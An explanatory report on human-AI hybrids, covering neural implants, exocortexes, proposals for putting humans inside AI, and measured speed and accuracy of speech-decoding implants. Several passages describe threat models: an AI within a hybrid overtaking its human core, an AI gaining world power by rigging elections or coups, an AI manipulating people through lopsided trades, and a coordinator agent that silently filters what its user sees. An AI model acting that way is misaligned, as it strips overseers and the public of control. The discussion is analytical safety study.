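# Human-AI hybrids: neural implants, the exocortex and the second transition

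## What a human-AI hybrid is

A human-AI hybrid is a system of one or more people and AI components that acts as one agent. Its human core is the people whose values and decisions should direct it. Some writers on AI safety think hybrids could lead to superintelligence, an intellect far above the best human minds, without anyone having to build a separate machine and give it human values.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, state the difficulty briefly. People might take part in a superintelligence as working components, but a more powerful AI could then appear inside the same system and no longer need them. They call this the "second transition", credit the point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and conclude that any such system would have to create an "AI police" to prevent it. (The first transition is the arrival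 of superintelligence itself, with humans or simulations of them still on board.)

Turchin and colleagues sort safety proposals into local and global ones. A local solution makes one AI safe, for instance by confining it. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous, and they find four kinds: ban the technology, let the first superintelligent AI prevent all others, let many AIs hold each other in check, or put humans inside the AI. Hybrids belong to the last kind. A hybrid that works perfectly in one laboratory is still only a local solution, because it does nothing about AIs built elsewhere.

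### The terms

Bostrom (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Erler and Müller (2025) quote this definition in *AI as IA*, a chapter on AI as a means of human enhancement, along with Bostrom's remark that it leaves open how the intellect is built. A person joined to enough machinery could therefore qualify, as could a data centre. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess.

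A singleton, also Bostrom's term, is a single decision-making body at the highest level of the world that can prevent threats to its rule. A world government that no country could defy would be one, and so would the first superintelligent AI if it stopped everyone else from building a second. A singleton can also consist of many minds. Turchin and colleagues describe a "Multipolar Singleton", in which many AIs with different values coordinate the world through constant negotiation and trade.

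Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. A scheduling assistant that cancels a man's surgery because he told it to keep Friday free is misaligned in a small way. The harm such a mistake can do depends partly on how much the system does without being asked. A tool AI answers questions or performs set tasks on request and pursues no goals of its own. A translation program, for example, returns a paragraph in French and then stops. An agent AI plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. To fix a bug, for example, it reads the code, changes something, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail.

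A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain, or does both. Invasive BCIs use surgically implanted electrodes, while non-invasive ones, such as EEG headbands, pick up brain activity from outside the skull. Erler and Müller note that implants give finer readings but risk bleeding, infection and brain damage. People with paralysis have used BCIs to control wheelchairs and robotic arms. A program called a decoder, now usually a neural network, turns brain signals into commands, text or speech.

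An exocortex is computing outside the brain that serves a person as extra memory, perception or reasoning. It may work with or without an implant. A modest example is an archive of everything a lawyer has read, with software that brings up the right case while she drafts.

Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between improving a person's abilities and giving that person outside help, such as a calculator that multiplies correctly without making its user better at arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for changes in a person's own functioning, and use "intellectual augmentation" for a wider class that also includes outside help with thinking and decisions. By that test, much of an exocortex would be augmentation but not enhancement. The distinction matters for hybrids because the human core has to judge what the rest of the system produces, and people who have become better at a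 piece of reasoning can judge it better than people who have handed it over.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, replaces the living brain with a computer simulation of it, detailed enough to think as that brain does. A physicist's upload would remember her students and could continue her half-finished proof. Turchin and colleagues thought the technique was "still far away, if possible at all".

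### From symbiosis to the exocortex

The plan of joining a person and a computer into one thinking system is older than the personal computer. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) takes its title from biology, where the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. Licklider had begun by tracking his own work in the spring and summer of 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of the time he regarded as technical thinking went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to put six sets of results on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

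Licklider proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. Most later proposals divide the labour in the same way, though Licklider based the division on a record of his own habits, which he admitted was weak evidence.

Licklider did not count every combination of people and machines as symbiosis. In some large computer-centred systems, engineers had tried to automate everything and kept human operators only for the functions they could not automate. The people in such a system "are there more to help than to be helped". He also did not expect symbiosis to last. He conceded that thinking would belong to machines alone in the distant future, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance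 by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The idea of a second transition is therefore nearly as old as the idea of the hybrid, though Licklider did not treat it as a worry.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, defined the system to be improved more broadly, as a trained human being together with his artefacts, language and methods of work. He imagined an architect designing a building at a screen three feet across with the help of a computer, his "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, keeps the architect's lists, and computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design choice. Engelbart recommended taking the quickest gains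 first, then using the added ability to reach the next ones, and he wanted to start with computer programmers. A group that followed this advice would slowly improve itself, with people involved at every step.

W. Ross Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented intelligence amplification as an alternative to pure AI for reaching superhuman intellect. He thought it would probably be much easier, because the hardest development problems have been solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His suggestions ranged from mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments to direct links into the brain.

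Vinge had hoped that amplifying humans would also turn out to be the safer path, but he reports that he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans deadly about competition, so he thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human. Anyone who argues that a hybrid is safe because it has a person at its center needs to answer this objection for the particular person involved.

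The word "exocortex" came a few years later. Houston (2025), in *Origins of the Term Exocortex*, recalls coining it in late 1999 as a student of cognitive science, and publishing a definition in May 2000: an organ outside the brain that aids in high-level thinking. In a comment under *Found Words* (2005), a blog post about the word, someone who is evidently Houston dates the coinage to October or November 1998 and acknowledges that the word had been coined several times. Houston now explains that he had in mind a regulatory layer that would monitor a person's mental state, guide attention, correct faulty reasoning and help to hold goals steady, much as the neocortex regulates older parts of the brain.

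Few people use the word that way. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) made it popular, and Sandberg (2021), in *Post-Human Design*, opens with a passage from the novel about a man for whom "too many threads of his consciousness seem to live outside his head". Yager (2024), in *Towards a Science Exocortex*, proposes a swarm of AI agents for a single scientist. Each agent would speed up particular research tasks, and communication among the agents would extend the scientist's "cognition and volition". *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to students who think with the help of AI, if they couple it properly to their own thinking. Houston regards most such uses as diluted, but his comment in 2005 was more relaxed. He thought the encyclopedia article he had just drafted focused too much on neural implants, and he found the looser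 sense already useful.

This report uses the looser sense, but the stricter one points to a difference in who controls whom. Yager's agents carry out what the scientist wants, but Houston's regulator would influence the wants themselves, or at least the attention and reasoning behind them. Yager would also add agents to a person, whereas Turchin and colleagues wrote in 2019 of adding tool AIs.

### Seven ways to put people inside an AI

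Turchin and colleagues list seven designs:

1. One enhanced person. A human core improves itself with neural implants, tool AIs and an exocortex, or an emulation of a person takes the place of the core. They hold that this design has no alignment problem, because it contains only one agent.
2. A network of linked people. Self-improving "posthumans" connect through neural interfaces, in a combination of social networks, blockchain and Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. Some kinds of medical AI might grow into such a network.
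3. Genetically enhanced people, whose greater intelligence comes from changes to their genes.
4. A swarm of uploads. Many emulated people together amount to a superintelligence.
5. A single upload as guardian. Nobody makes a second upload, and the first works as an "AI Nanny" that prevents any other superintelligence from emerging.
6. A self-improving organisation. Superintelligence is a property of the whole body, including its employees, owners, computers and capacity to build hardware.
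7. An AI-state. A country takes on AI gradually and keeps most of its laws, values, people and territory, which is most likely if AI advances over years and not in a sudden leap.

In the fourth entry, the swarm stays human only if it does not evolve into "a more effective and less human form", and Turchin and colleagues say that this would happen "for some unknown reason". Such a change would be the second transition, this time among uploads, and nothing in the design prevents it.

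The sections below focus on the enhanced person and the network of linked people, and use the other five designs for comparison. Turchin and colleagues did not present these two as the most promising. The approaches they considered safest to extend to the whole world included research on uploads and self-improving organisations, but not implants. The single enhanced person is still the simplest case to examine, because in an organisation or a state, disagreements among members complicate the question of whether any human is in control.

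### An imagined researcher

Suppose, as an updated version of Engelbart's architect, a battery materials researcher has an implant in a part of her brain that controls speech. A decoder turns the words she silently tries to say into text, so she can ask a question or give an order without typing. The implant only reads brain activity, so answers come back through a screen and an earpiece. She is healthy, unlike the usual recipient, since Erler and Müller describe BCIs as primarily therapeutic devices.

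Her exocortex begins with a memory system that stores every paper she has opened, every measurement from her laboratory and the transcripts of her meetings. It retrieves whatever seems relevant to her current work. Four AI agents use the same memory. One reads new publications, another writes and runs simulations, and a third plans experiments and reserves time on the laboratory's robots. The fourth, a coordinator, divides her requests among the others and chooses which of their results to show her.

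One morning she wonders why a promising electrolyte fails after two hundred charging cycles. The decoder passes her question to the coordinator. The memory system finds a similar failure from three years earlier, and the simulation agent models six hundred variants of the material while she is in a meeting. By the afternoon she has two possible explanations on her screen, each with an experiment that would test it. She picks one, partly on a hunch, and approves the purchase of the chemicals.

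In the day's work, she only asked the question, made the choice and gave the approval. The agents produced eleven explanations, and the coordinator dropped nine before she saw any. She can rewrite the coordinator's instructions or switch off any of the agents, but she has no time to check six hundred simulations. If five colleagues with the same equipment link their implants and memory systems to hers, they form a small version of the network, with six people in the human core sharing one coordinator.

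## The argument that a hybrid has no alignment problem

Moral philosophers have found no satisfactory way to write down human values, which is a serious difficulty for anyone programming them into a machine. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) give the example of a machine whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. It might alter people's brains to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

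A person already has human values, without anyone writing them down, so engineers who could make a person superintelligent could apparently skip the hardest step of alignment. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the bold claim that superhuman minds organised like the human brain would solve the problems of alignment and control "by avoiding them entirely". The claim depends on such minds arriving before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.

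For a human-AI hybrid, the argument needs more than that. It has four premises:

1. The person at the core has acceptable values.
2. Enhancement preserves those values.
3. The person keeps control of the added parts.
4. The hybrid becomes capable enough, soon enough, to matter.

If all four are true, a superintelligence will act on acceptable human values that nobody had to program. But any of them could be false for the battery researcher with the speech implant and four AI agents. She might be glad to ruin a rival laboratory, in which case more ability would let her do more harm. She might be kind when the surgeon operates and indifferent to other people after ten years of enhancement. Her values might stay the same while her coordinator, by choosing what she sees, comes to decide everything important. Or she and her equipment might work perfectly, but a company elsewhere might finish an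 autonomous superintelligence first.

Most objections to hybrids challenge one of these four premises. The second transition is a loss of control, which an AI police is meant to prevent. Evidence that long use of a machine changes what people want counts against the premise that values are preserved. Forecasts about implants and AI bear on whether the hybrid arrives in time. The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent.

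The first premise is easy to overlook. The candidates in *Biological superintelligence* include emulations and people with implants, but also simulations that copy the brain's general organisation without copying any particular brain. Such a simulation would not have any particular person's values. A human-like design would not guarantee acceptable values either, since tyrants have human brains too. Replies to the post raised concerns about other premises. One described the "Dr. Octopus" problem, named after the villain in *Spider-Man 2* whose mechanical arms run on an AI that takes control of him. Another doubted that uploading or good enough BCIs would come before AGI.

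### Starting from a decent mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this strategy augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains, Bostrom thinks developers can either limit what an AI is able to do, so that it poses no threat whatever its motives, or select its motives. Augmentation is one of four ways he describes of selecting motives. The other three are writing down rules or values for the AI to follow, giving it modest goals that keep its activities small, and having it work out what people would want if they thought about the matter long and hard.

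Augmentation is no use for a newly written AI, because the AI has no acceptable motives to start from. It is an option for brain emulations, biologically enhanced people, people with BCIs, and organisations, all of which begin with ordinary human beings. Bostrom says augmentation may become more attractive in proportion to "our despair at the other approaches". Much of the enthusiasm for hybrids fits this description, but the failure of one method is no evidence that another will work.

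Bostrom's main worry was that human motivation is complicated and poorly understood, and might not survive a huge increase in intelligence. An emulation could keep a person's intellect but lose part of her personality. Biological enhancement might subtly alter motives. Enhancing an organisation or a network might make it treat outsiders, or its own members, worse. The project's sponsors would therefore struggle to get any guarantee about what the finished mind would want. Bostrom thought that an AI with a clean mathematical design, however alien, might be easier to inspect, and that developers might even be able to prove things about how it works.

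That comparison now looks more favourable to augmentation than it did in 2014. Bostrom noted that some neural networks are opaque because their representations need not match human concepts, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Nobody can fully read the mind of an enhanced person or of one of these systems, but people at least have long experience of judging other people.

In *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant considered augmentation riskier than the other methods if developers relied on it alone. The participant argued that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, so an emulation of a decent person might turn on its makers once they extended its abilities, and suggested that an engineered AI with years of testing could be a safer starting point. Injury is only a loose analogy for careful enhancement,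 but it shows that character depends on physical details of the brain, which an engineer could disturb by accident.

Nearly all of these worries are about whether enhancement preserves values. Few are about how to find a person with acceptable motives, because augmentation by definition starts from such motives.

### One agent or two

Turchin and colleagues see no alignment problem within a single enhanced person, because the hybrid is one agent "whose value system is evolving". Their claim is stronger than that of Bostrom, who treats augmentation as one uncertain way to get good motives.

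Whether the hybrid contains one agent depends on what its builders add to the person. Turchin and colleagues had tool AIs in mind, and a woman with a hundred calculators and translation programs is still one agent. But the battery researcher's four assistants are agent AIs, and each of them could pursue something other than what she intends. The hybrid is one agent only if she controls its parts, so it would be circular to argue that she controls them because the hybrid is one agent.

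Strad, a recent graduate who wrote about merging with AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoped that an AI which was part of a person would have motives more closely tied to human ones than programming could achieve. Strad also asked whether being connected to a superintelligence would give people full control of it. The connection alone would not guarantee this, because the AI could also influence people through it.

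The word "evolving" also implies that the core person's values will change. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that earlier generations often had different values from later ones, and that this is not necessarily bad. They want to secure a short list of very basic values that they believe the vast majority of people would agree with: avoiding unnecessary suffering, preserving humanity, and forbidding anyone to reprogram another person's brain by force. The argument for hybrids is more plausible if the "acceptable values" that enhancement has to preserve are something like this list.

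Turchin and colleagues caution that if the core person is not aligned with the rest of humanity, the same misalignment problem could appear, so that person's ethics "are crucial". This weakens the original claim considerably, because even if the person and her machine share the same values, those values can still conflict with everyone else's.

### Merging to gain time

Sotala and Yampolskiy present a more modest case for merging, which is that gains in AGI's abilities would in principle be no problem if people could improve themselves to the same level. The proposals in their survey range from gradually replacing body parts with machinery to Turney's idea of linking an AGI directly to a human brain so that the two become one entity. Kurzweil expected BCIs first, then tiny robots in the brain, and finally full uploading. Enhanced people might also become better at solving hard problems in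 general, including what to do about AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the same ability would make dangerous technologies easier to develop, so it might be necessary to improve people's morals along with their intelligence.

De Garis objected that merging was pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AGI. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers but made the same argument, and he thought the connection would let people keep pace with AGI for only a couple of extra decades. If they are right, the person would contribute less and less to the hybrid's thinking, perhaps without ever losing a struggle for control.

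Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that whether a hybrid keeps human values depends on how engineers extend the brain. An extension that shares the brain's basic architecture and integrates with it gradually might leave its owner roughly human, with her original values. Programs very unlike a brain could substantially change how the original brain works, and smaller differences might still produce what they call "cyborg values". An exocortex made of present-day AI agents looks much more like those programs than like an extension built on the brain's own architecture.

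In their introduction, Sotala and Yampolskiy list merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses, alongside regulation, confining AGI, AIs that only answer questions, and AIs deliberately built with motivational weaknesses. In their conclusion they say only that enhancement could help "somewhat reduce" the risk. They prefer uploading to implants because the slow biological part would hold back a partly biological mind, though even uploads would probably fall behind AGI eventually. They hope uploads can help control unsafe AGIs until someone builds safe ones. On this view, the hybrid has to keep up only for a while, but somebody still has to solve the alignment problem.

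### Musk's and Altman's reasons

The best-known supporters of merging, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both build AI. Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, interviewed Musk before Neuralink was publicly known, for a series by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. In remarks that Inverse quoted at length, Musk said it would be very dangerous for one company or a small group to control advanced AI, partly because a dictator could send an intelligence agency to steal it. He said that people already have a digital extension of themselves, and that a faster link between it and the cortex would turn each of them into an "AI-human symbiote". If everyone who wanted the link could have it, he argued, people would not have to fear an evil dictator AI, "because we are the AI collectively".

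Musk relies on there being a great many people, so he does not need to find one good person for the core. His later remarks are more about communication. In MuskWiki's *Human AI symbiosis*, a collection of his statements, he argues that people could "better align collective human will with AI" if they could put out information much faster. He compares a slow human to a tree, which nobody can serve well because nobody can tell what it wants. A faster link would help an AI whose goal was already to do what people ask, but it would not give an AI that goal.

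Musk has since become much less hopeful about control. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 interview, he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by about 2031 and people to lose control by about 2036. In that interview he proposed that rival AI laboratories review each other's most advanced models. In another, he said he wanted to ensure humans were at least "along for the ride", a much weaker aim than humans collectively being the AI. His prediction is hard to reconcile with his 2016 hope, because if humans lose control that soon, either too few will have merged by then or merging will not have given them control.

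Altman gives a different reason in *The Merge* (2017). He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so people and AIs should become "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He calls this "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he offers is that people serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) Altman's merge could involve electrodes in the brain, but it could also happen without surgery, if everyone became very close friends with a chatbot.

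Humans already belong to one species and still fight over who should dominate, so merging would not remove the motive for conflict. The members of the team would already have to care about everyone's well-being. Altman's examples also weaken his case on the question of control, because they describe software steering people. He believed that the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do, and social media feeds and search engines determine how they feel and what they think. He admits that he found the algorithms very hard to resist.

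Altman's view seems to have changed less than Musk's. In a June 2025 essay quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", much as he had described a gradual process eight years earlier. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI, which he heads, led an investment in his BCI start-up, Merge Labs. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, treats the whole idea as a sales pitch presented as a prediction. Altman's interest in the company does not make his view wrong, but the investment means that the head of a leading AI company may also influence who gets an implant and on what terms.

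Some people support merging because they see no tolerable alternative. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* concludes that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Its author finds it hard to imagine how humans could keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of people and machines. This may be a good reason to work on hybrids, but it leaves open whether the people in them would have any better grasp.

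### The missing cyborgs

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks the whole debate starts from a false contrast between humans and intelligent machines. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he discusses Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that takes over the planet to collect paper clips and destroys humanity almost incidentally. Fuller objects that the story depends on this contrast and asks, "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" He argues that human and machine identities may merge, and that what makes someone human is the character of the mind, which could perhaps exist better somewhere other than in an upright ape. He also accuses Bostrom of treating risk purely as a threat and underestimating how well people adapt.

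This is a fair complaint about the paper-clip story but not about the book. Bostrom discusses BCIs there at some length and includes them among the possible starting points for augmentation, but he doubts that healthy people will gain enough from an implant to justify brain surgery any time soon.

Fuller thinks the main danger is what social psychologists call "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want the world they consider most likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. A new technology then counts as a success if its users, or perhaps their children, have changed their values enough to approve of the result. Fuller grants that people who formed their values earlier, or who did not survive the change, might not agree. For the same reason, an enhanced person's assurance that she still has the right values would be weak evidence that enhancement preserved them.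 Someone would have to compare her later conduct with what she cared about before.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* takes the opposite view from Fuller, arguing that Altman's good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. On that view, all four premises could be true and the result would still be a catastrophe, because the survivors would not be human. Fuller could describe the same future as humanity continuing in a better form. Both sides would presumably accept "preserving humanity" as a basic value, so even Sotala and Yampolskiy's short list leaves the core person with much to decide.

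### Who would be the core

Brain implants now usually go to patients, which makes sense for surgery but doesn't select people for their ethics. If implants started to make healthy people far more capable, a company might choose an employee, its founder might volunteer, or an army might choose an officer. Whoever paid would probably have more influence on the choice than anyone concerned with the candidate's character. The sponsor might also keep some control over the hybrid. If an employer owns the battery researcher's servers and writes her coordinator's instructions, the employer's values direct the hybrid at least as much as hers do.

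A committee that tried to choose for character could not rely on training to give a promising candidate good values. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that society knows no reliable method of instilling chosen values in people, despite a long history of trying. They cite research which found that therapy for psychopaths does not work and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate others. Other researchers are more optimistic about treatment. If the finding is correct, it is a small example of enhancement that improves a person's abilities and leaves bad values in place.

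The committee would have to rely largely on the candidate's past conduct. But she has behaved well among people who could refuse, sue or dismiss her, and once enhanced she might not depend on any of them. Nobody could observe beforehand how she would behave without those restraints. She would also have a strong reason to seem better than she was.

Even a decent person would face choices that decency does not settle. A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book imagined a world in which some people want as many children as possible, others want to protect a pristine environment, and others want to live as long as they can. They can't all get everything they want. Today they have to bargain, and the losers can try again, but a superintelligent core could settle the matter by her own preferences. Those preferences might also change. Another participant declined a cookie for health reasons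 but would eat it after learning they had three months to live, and considered both choices authentic.

Turchin and colleagues describe a scenario, taken from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which the first superintelligent AI gains world power by earning money and then rigging elections or staging coups. An enhanced person might find this easier than a machine would, since she can already own companies and stand for office in her own name. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that very intelligent AGIs could persuade people to make a series of trades that respected everyone's property rights but left those people with almost nothing. This depends on the difference in intelligence, so a person with a sufficiently capable exocortex could do it too.

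The same power could do a lot of good. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that if a group of researchers became the first uploads and ran much faster than everyone else, the group would have more time to work on safe AI and might not have to trade safety for speed. The researchers would also need to be "extremely reliable and trustworthy", because they might wield tremendous power. Anyone who proposes such a group has to explain who would check its members and how someone thinking at ordinary speed could do it.

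A defender of hybrids can reply that the core person only has to be better than the likely alternative. An AI might be indifferent to human survival, whereas nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. This is a good reply if the danger is extinction, but a much weaker one if the danger is tyranny, because many people in history have wanted humanity to survive under their own rule. Vinge's reviewer, who thought that evolution had made humans deadly competitors, would not have agreed even that the person was safer than an AI.

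### Many people instead of one

Musk's answer is to give everyone the technology. Turchin and colleagues develop a similar idea in their proposal for a net of many AIs, and mention human augmentation as one way to increase the number and diversity of its members. No single set of values decides everything in the net, so good values are less likely to disappear. If one member leaves to improve itself without limit, the others combined will remain more intelligent than it for some time, probably long enough to stop it.

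This protection works only if the members are roughly equal. An expensive surgical product would not reach everyone at once, and its first users could use their advantage to get further ahead. Turchin and colleagues suggest that teams could share all their data and results so that none gains a lead. They acknowledge that some teams might use the others' work without sharing their own, and that Bostrom feared openness would speed up dangerous research. They also report his finding that the overall risk is smaller when fewer teams compete to build AI. If companies race to enhance their customers, adding more companies could likewise increase the risk.

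A majority also would not always have time to act. Turchin and colleagues write that a single member could quickly kill everybody with a very large nuclear cobalt bomb or a dangerous virus. They answer that many AIs could probably watch each other closely enough to prevent this or contain the results. In a network of linked people, that would mean close surveillance of everyone.

Turchin and colleagues also consider networks with thousands to billions of members, each not significantly above human level. One bad member could do less harm in such a network, so each member's character would matter less. But only the network would be superintelligent, and its actions might not reflect its members' values. Similarly, six kind people can run a ruthless company if each handles one part of the business and nobody asks about the whole.

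A network of people is safer than a single core only while its members can refuse to go along with one another. If the battery researcher and her five colleagues share one coordinator, whoever writes its instructions influences all six of them. They can hardly correct each other's mistakes when the same program chooses what they all see. Closer links might end their disagreements altogether. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe minds joined by artificial connections, much as the two halves of a brain are joined, until most of them are no longer distinct people. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether a network of AIs would be stable, collapse into war or become a dictatorship.

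## What neural implants read and write, and how fast

The battery researcher gives her orders by silently trying to say them. Her nearest real counterpart is a man known as T15. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and strangers cannot understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He used it to talk with his family and friends and control his computer, and he kept a full-time job.

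### From neurons to words

Brain cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. T15's surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that drives the muscles of speech. The electrodes pick up spikes from nearby cells, along with the combined activity of larger groups. Wires through the skin carry these signals to computers on a cart. Software first reduces the signals to features, numbers that describe how much activity each electrode picked up in a short slice of time.

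The features go to the decoder, a neural network that estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely T15 is to be trying to make each of the sounds of English. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000. Suppose the decoder gives the first sound of a word a 55 per cent chance of being "b" and a 45 per cent chance of being "p", so that the word could be "bear" or "pear". If the sentence began "I ate a", the language model might rate "pear" a hundred times as likely as "bear", and the two estimates together would make "pear" about 80 times as likely. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on T15's voice before his illness can speak them.

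To train the decoder, engineers show the person a sentence, the person tries to say it, and the network adjusts until its output matches. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink did this with one participant in three stages. He spoke the sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally said them only in his mind. Brain signals drift over time, so T15's decoder keeps recalibrating in the background while he uses it.

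The language model makes the text more accurate overall, but it can make mistakes harder to notice because it steers the output toward word sequences that people are likely to use. T15 rated one sentence, about someone creating "a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct". A friend who reads that can ask what he meant, but an AI agent might act on it without asking. T15 can correct each sentence with his gaze or a cursor before he rates it. The battery researcher would need a similar step before her agents spent any money.

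### How good the readings are

Card and colleagues report word accuracy above 99 per cent and an average speed of 56 words a minute, but they measured the two under different conditions. The accuracy figure comes from tests in which T15 copied sentences from a screen. When he voiced the words as well as he could, accuracy was above 99 per cent at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent.

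The speed of 56 words a minute comes from T15's daily life, where he came to prefer silent speech because it took less effort. The decoder got 53 per cent of his 183,060 sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent and accepted 26 per cent as mostly correct. He judged strictly and would mark a sentence down for "cat" instead of "cats", and he often ran several sentences together. The share of individual words decoded correctly must therefore have been well above 53 per cent, but the exact share is unknown because only T15 knew what he had meant to say.

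The improvement over earlier implants is much more in accuracy than in speed. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes two earlier systems that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, each with roughly a quarter of the words wrong. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares such speeds with 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for natural conversation. T15 therefore communicates faster than a typical phone user types, but at about a third of the normal speaking pace.

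Other implants read attempted hand movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni, Acosta and colleagues (2026) had two paralysed people type on a virtual keyboard by trying to move their fingers. The faster reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the other reached 47 characters a minute, and notes that typing can be more private than speech.

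Practice accounted for much of the speed. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the faster typist, a man with a spinal cord injury, began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and learned to type roughly three times as fast with fingers he could not move. The decoder's design did not change, and its accuracy stayed about the same. Figures for new users may therefore understate what an implant can do.

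In the standard handwriting result, from 2021, a participant who imagined writing letters by hand produced about 90 characters a minute. The decoder had to tell apart only about 30 characters, as *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication* points out, while a Chinese writer uses thousands. The alternative to identifying each character directly is to reconstruct the path of the imagined pen.

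All these people have to attempt a movement. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) examined whether imagining the words is enough. Their four participants, including T15, each had between two and six grids of electrodes. Three tried to produce whole sentences by inner speech alone. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong, depending on the person. For the two who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was 26 to 54 per cent. Inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech in the recordings, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy.

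This similarity also creates a risk that the implant will pick up words its user never meant to send. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count coloured shapes, without telling them to say the numbers in their heads, and the decoded numbers rose as the count went on. In a test with seven words, they correctly identified 92 per cent of the words one participant heard, but only 80 per cent of the words the same person tried to say aloud. If the battery researcher's decoder had the same weakness, a colleague's remark might end up in her instructions.

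Free thought was much harder to read. When participants thought about a favourite food or a quotation from a film, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues also found two good ways to keep inner speech private. Brain activity contains a separate signal for the intention to move, so engineers can train a decoder to ignore speech that is only imagined. People who want to use inner speech can unlock the system by thinking of a keyword.

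### Counting in bits

Words a minute are no use for describing a cursor, so researchers convert both into bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a person who selects targets on a screen, the usual measure is the achieved bit rate:

log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of targets. The formula treats one of them as a delete key, which leaves N − 1 for the message. It subtracts errors because the user has to make another selection to delete each one. If a user with 36 targets makes 40 correct selections and four wrong ones in 60 seconds, the net is 36 selections. Each is worth the base-2 logarithm of 35, or about 5.13 bits, so the user conveys about 185 bits in a minute, or 3.1 bits a second. T15, who moves his cursor by imagining hand movements, averaged 2.9 bits a second in a test with a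 grid of targets.

Calculating the information rate of speech requires an assumption about how much information a letter carries. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, assume five letters per word and one bit per letter. One bit is low because English is predictable, and a reader who has seen "elephan" learns almost nothing from the "t". At 60 words a minute, or one word a second, speech carries five bits a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry 4.7 bits, and the same speech would carry 23.5 bits a second.

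The table converts several speeds at one bit a letter and ignores errors.

| Way of producing text | Speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Attempted typing (Jude and colleagues) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
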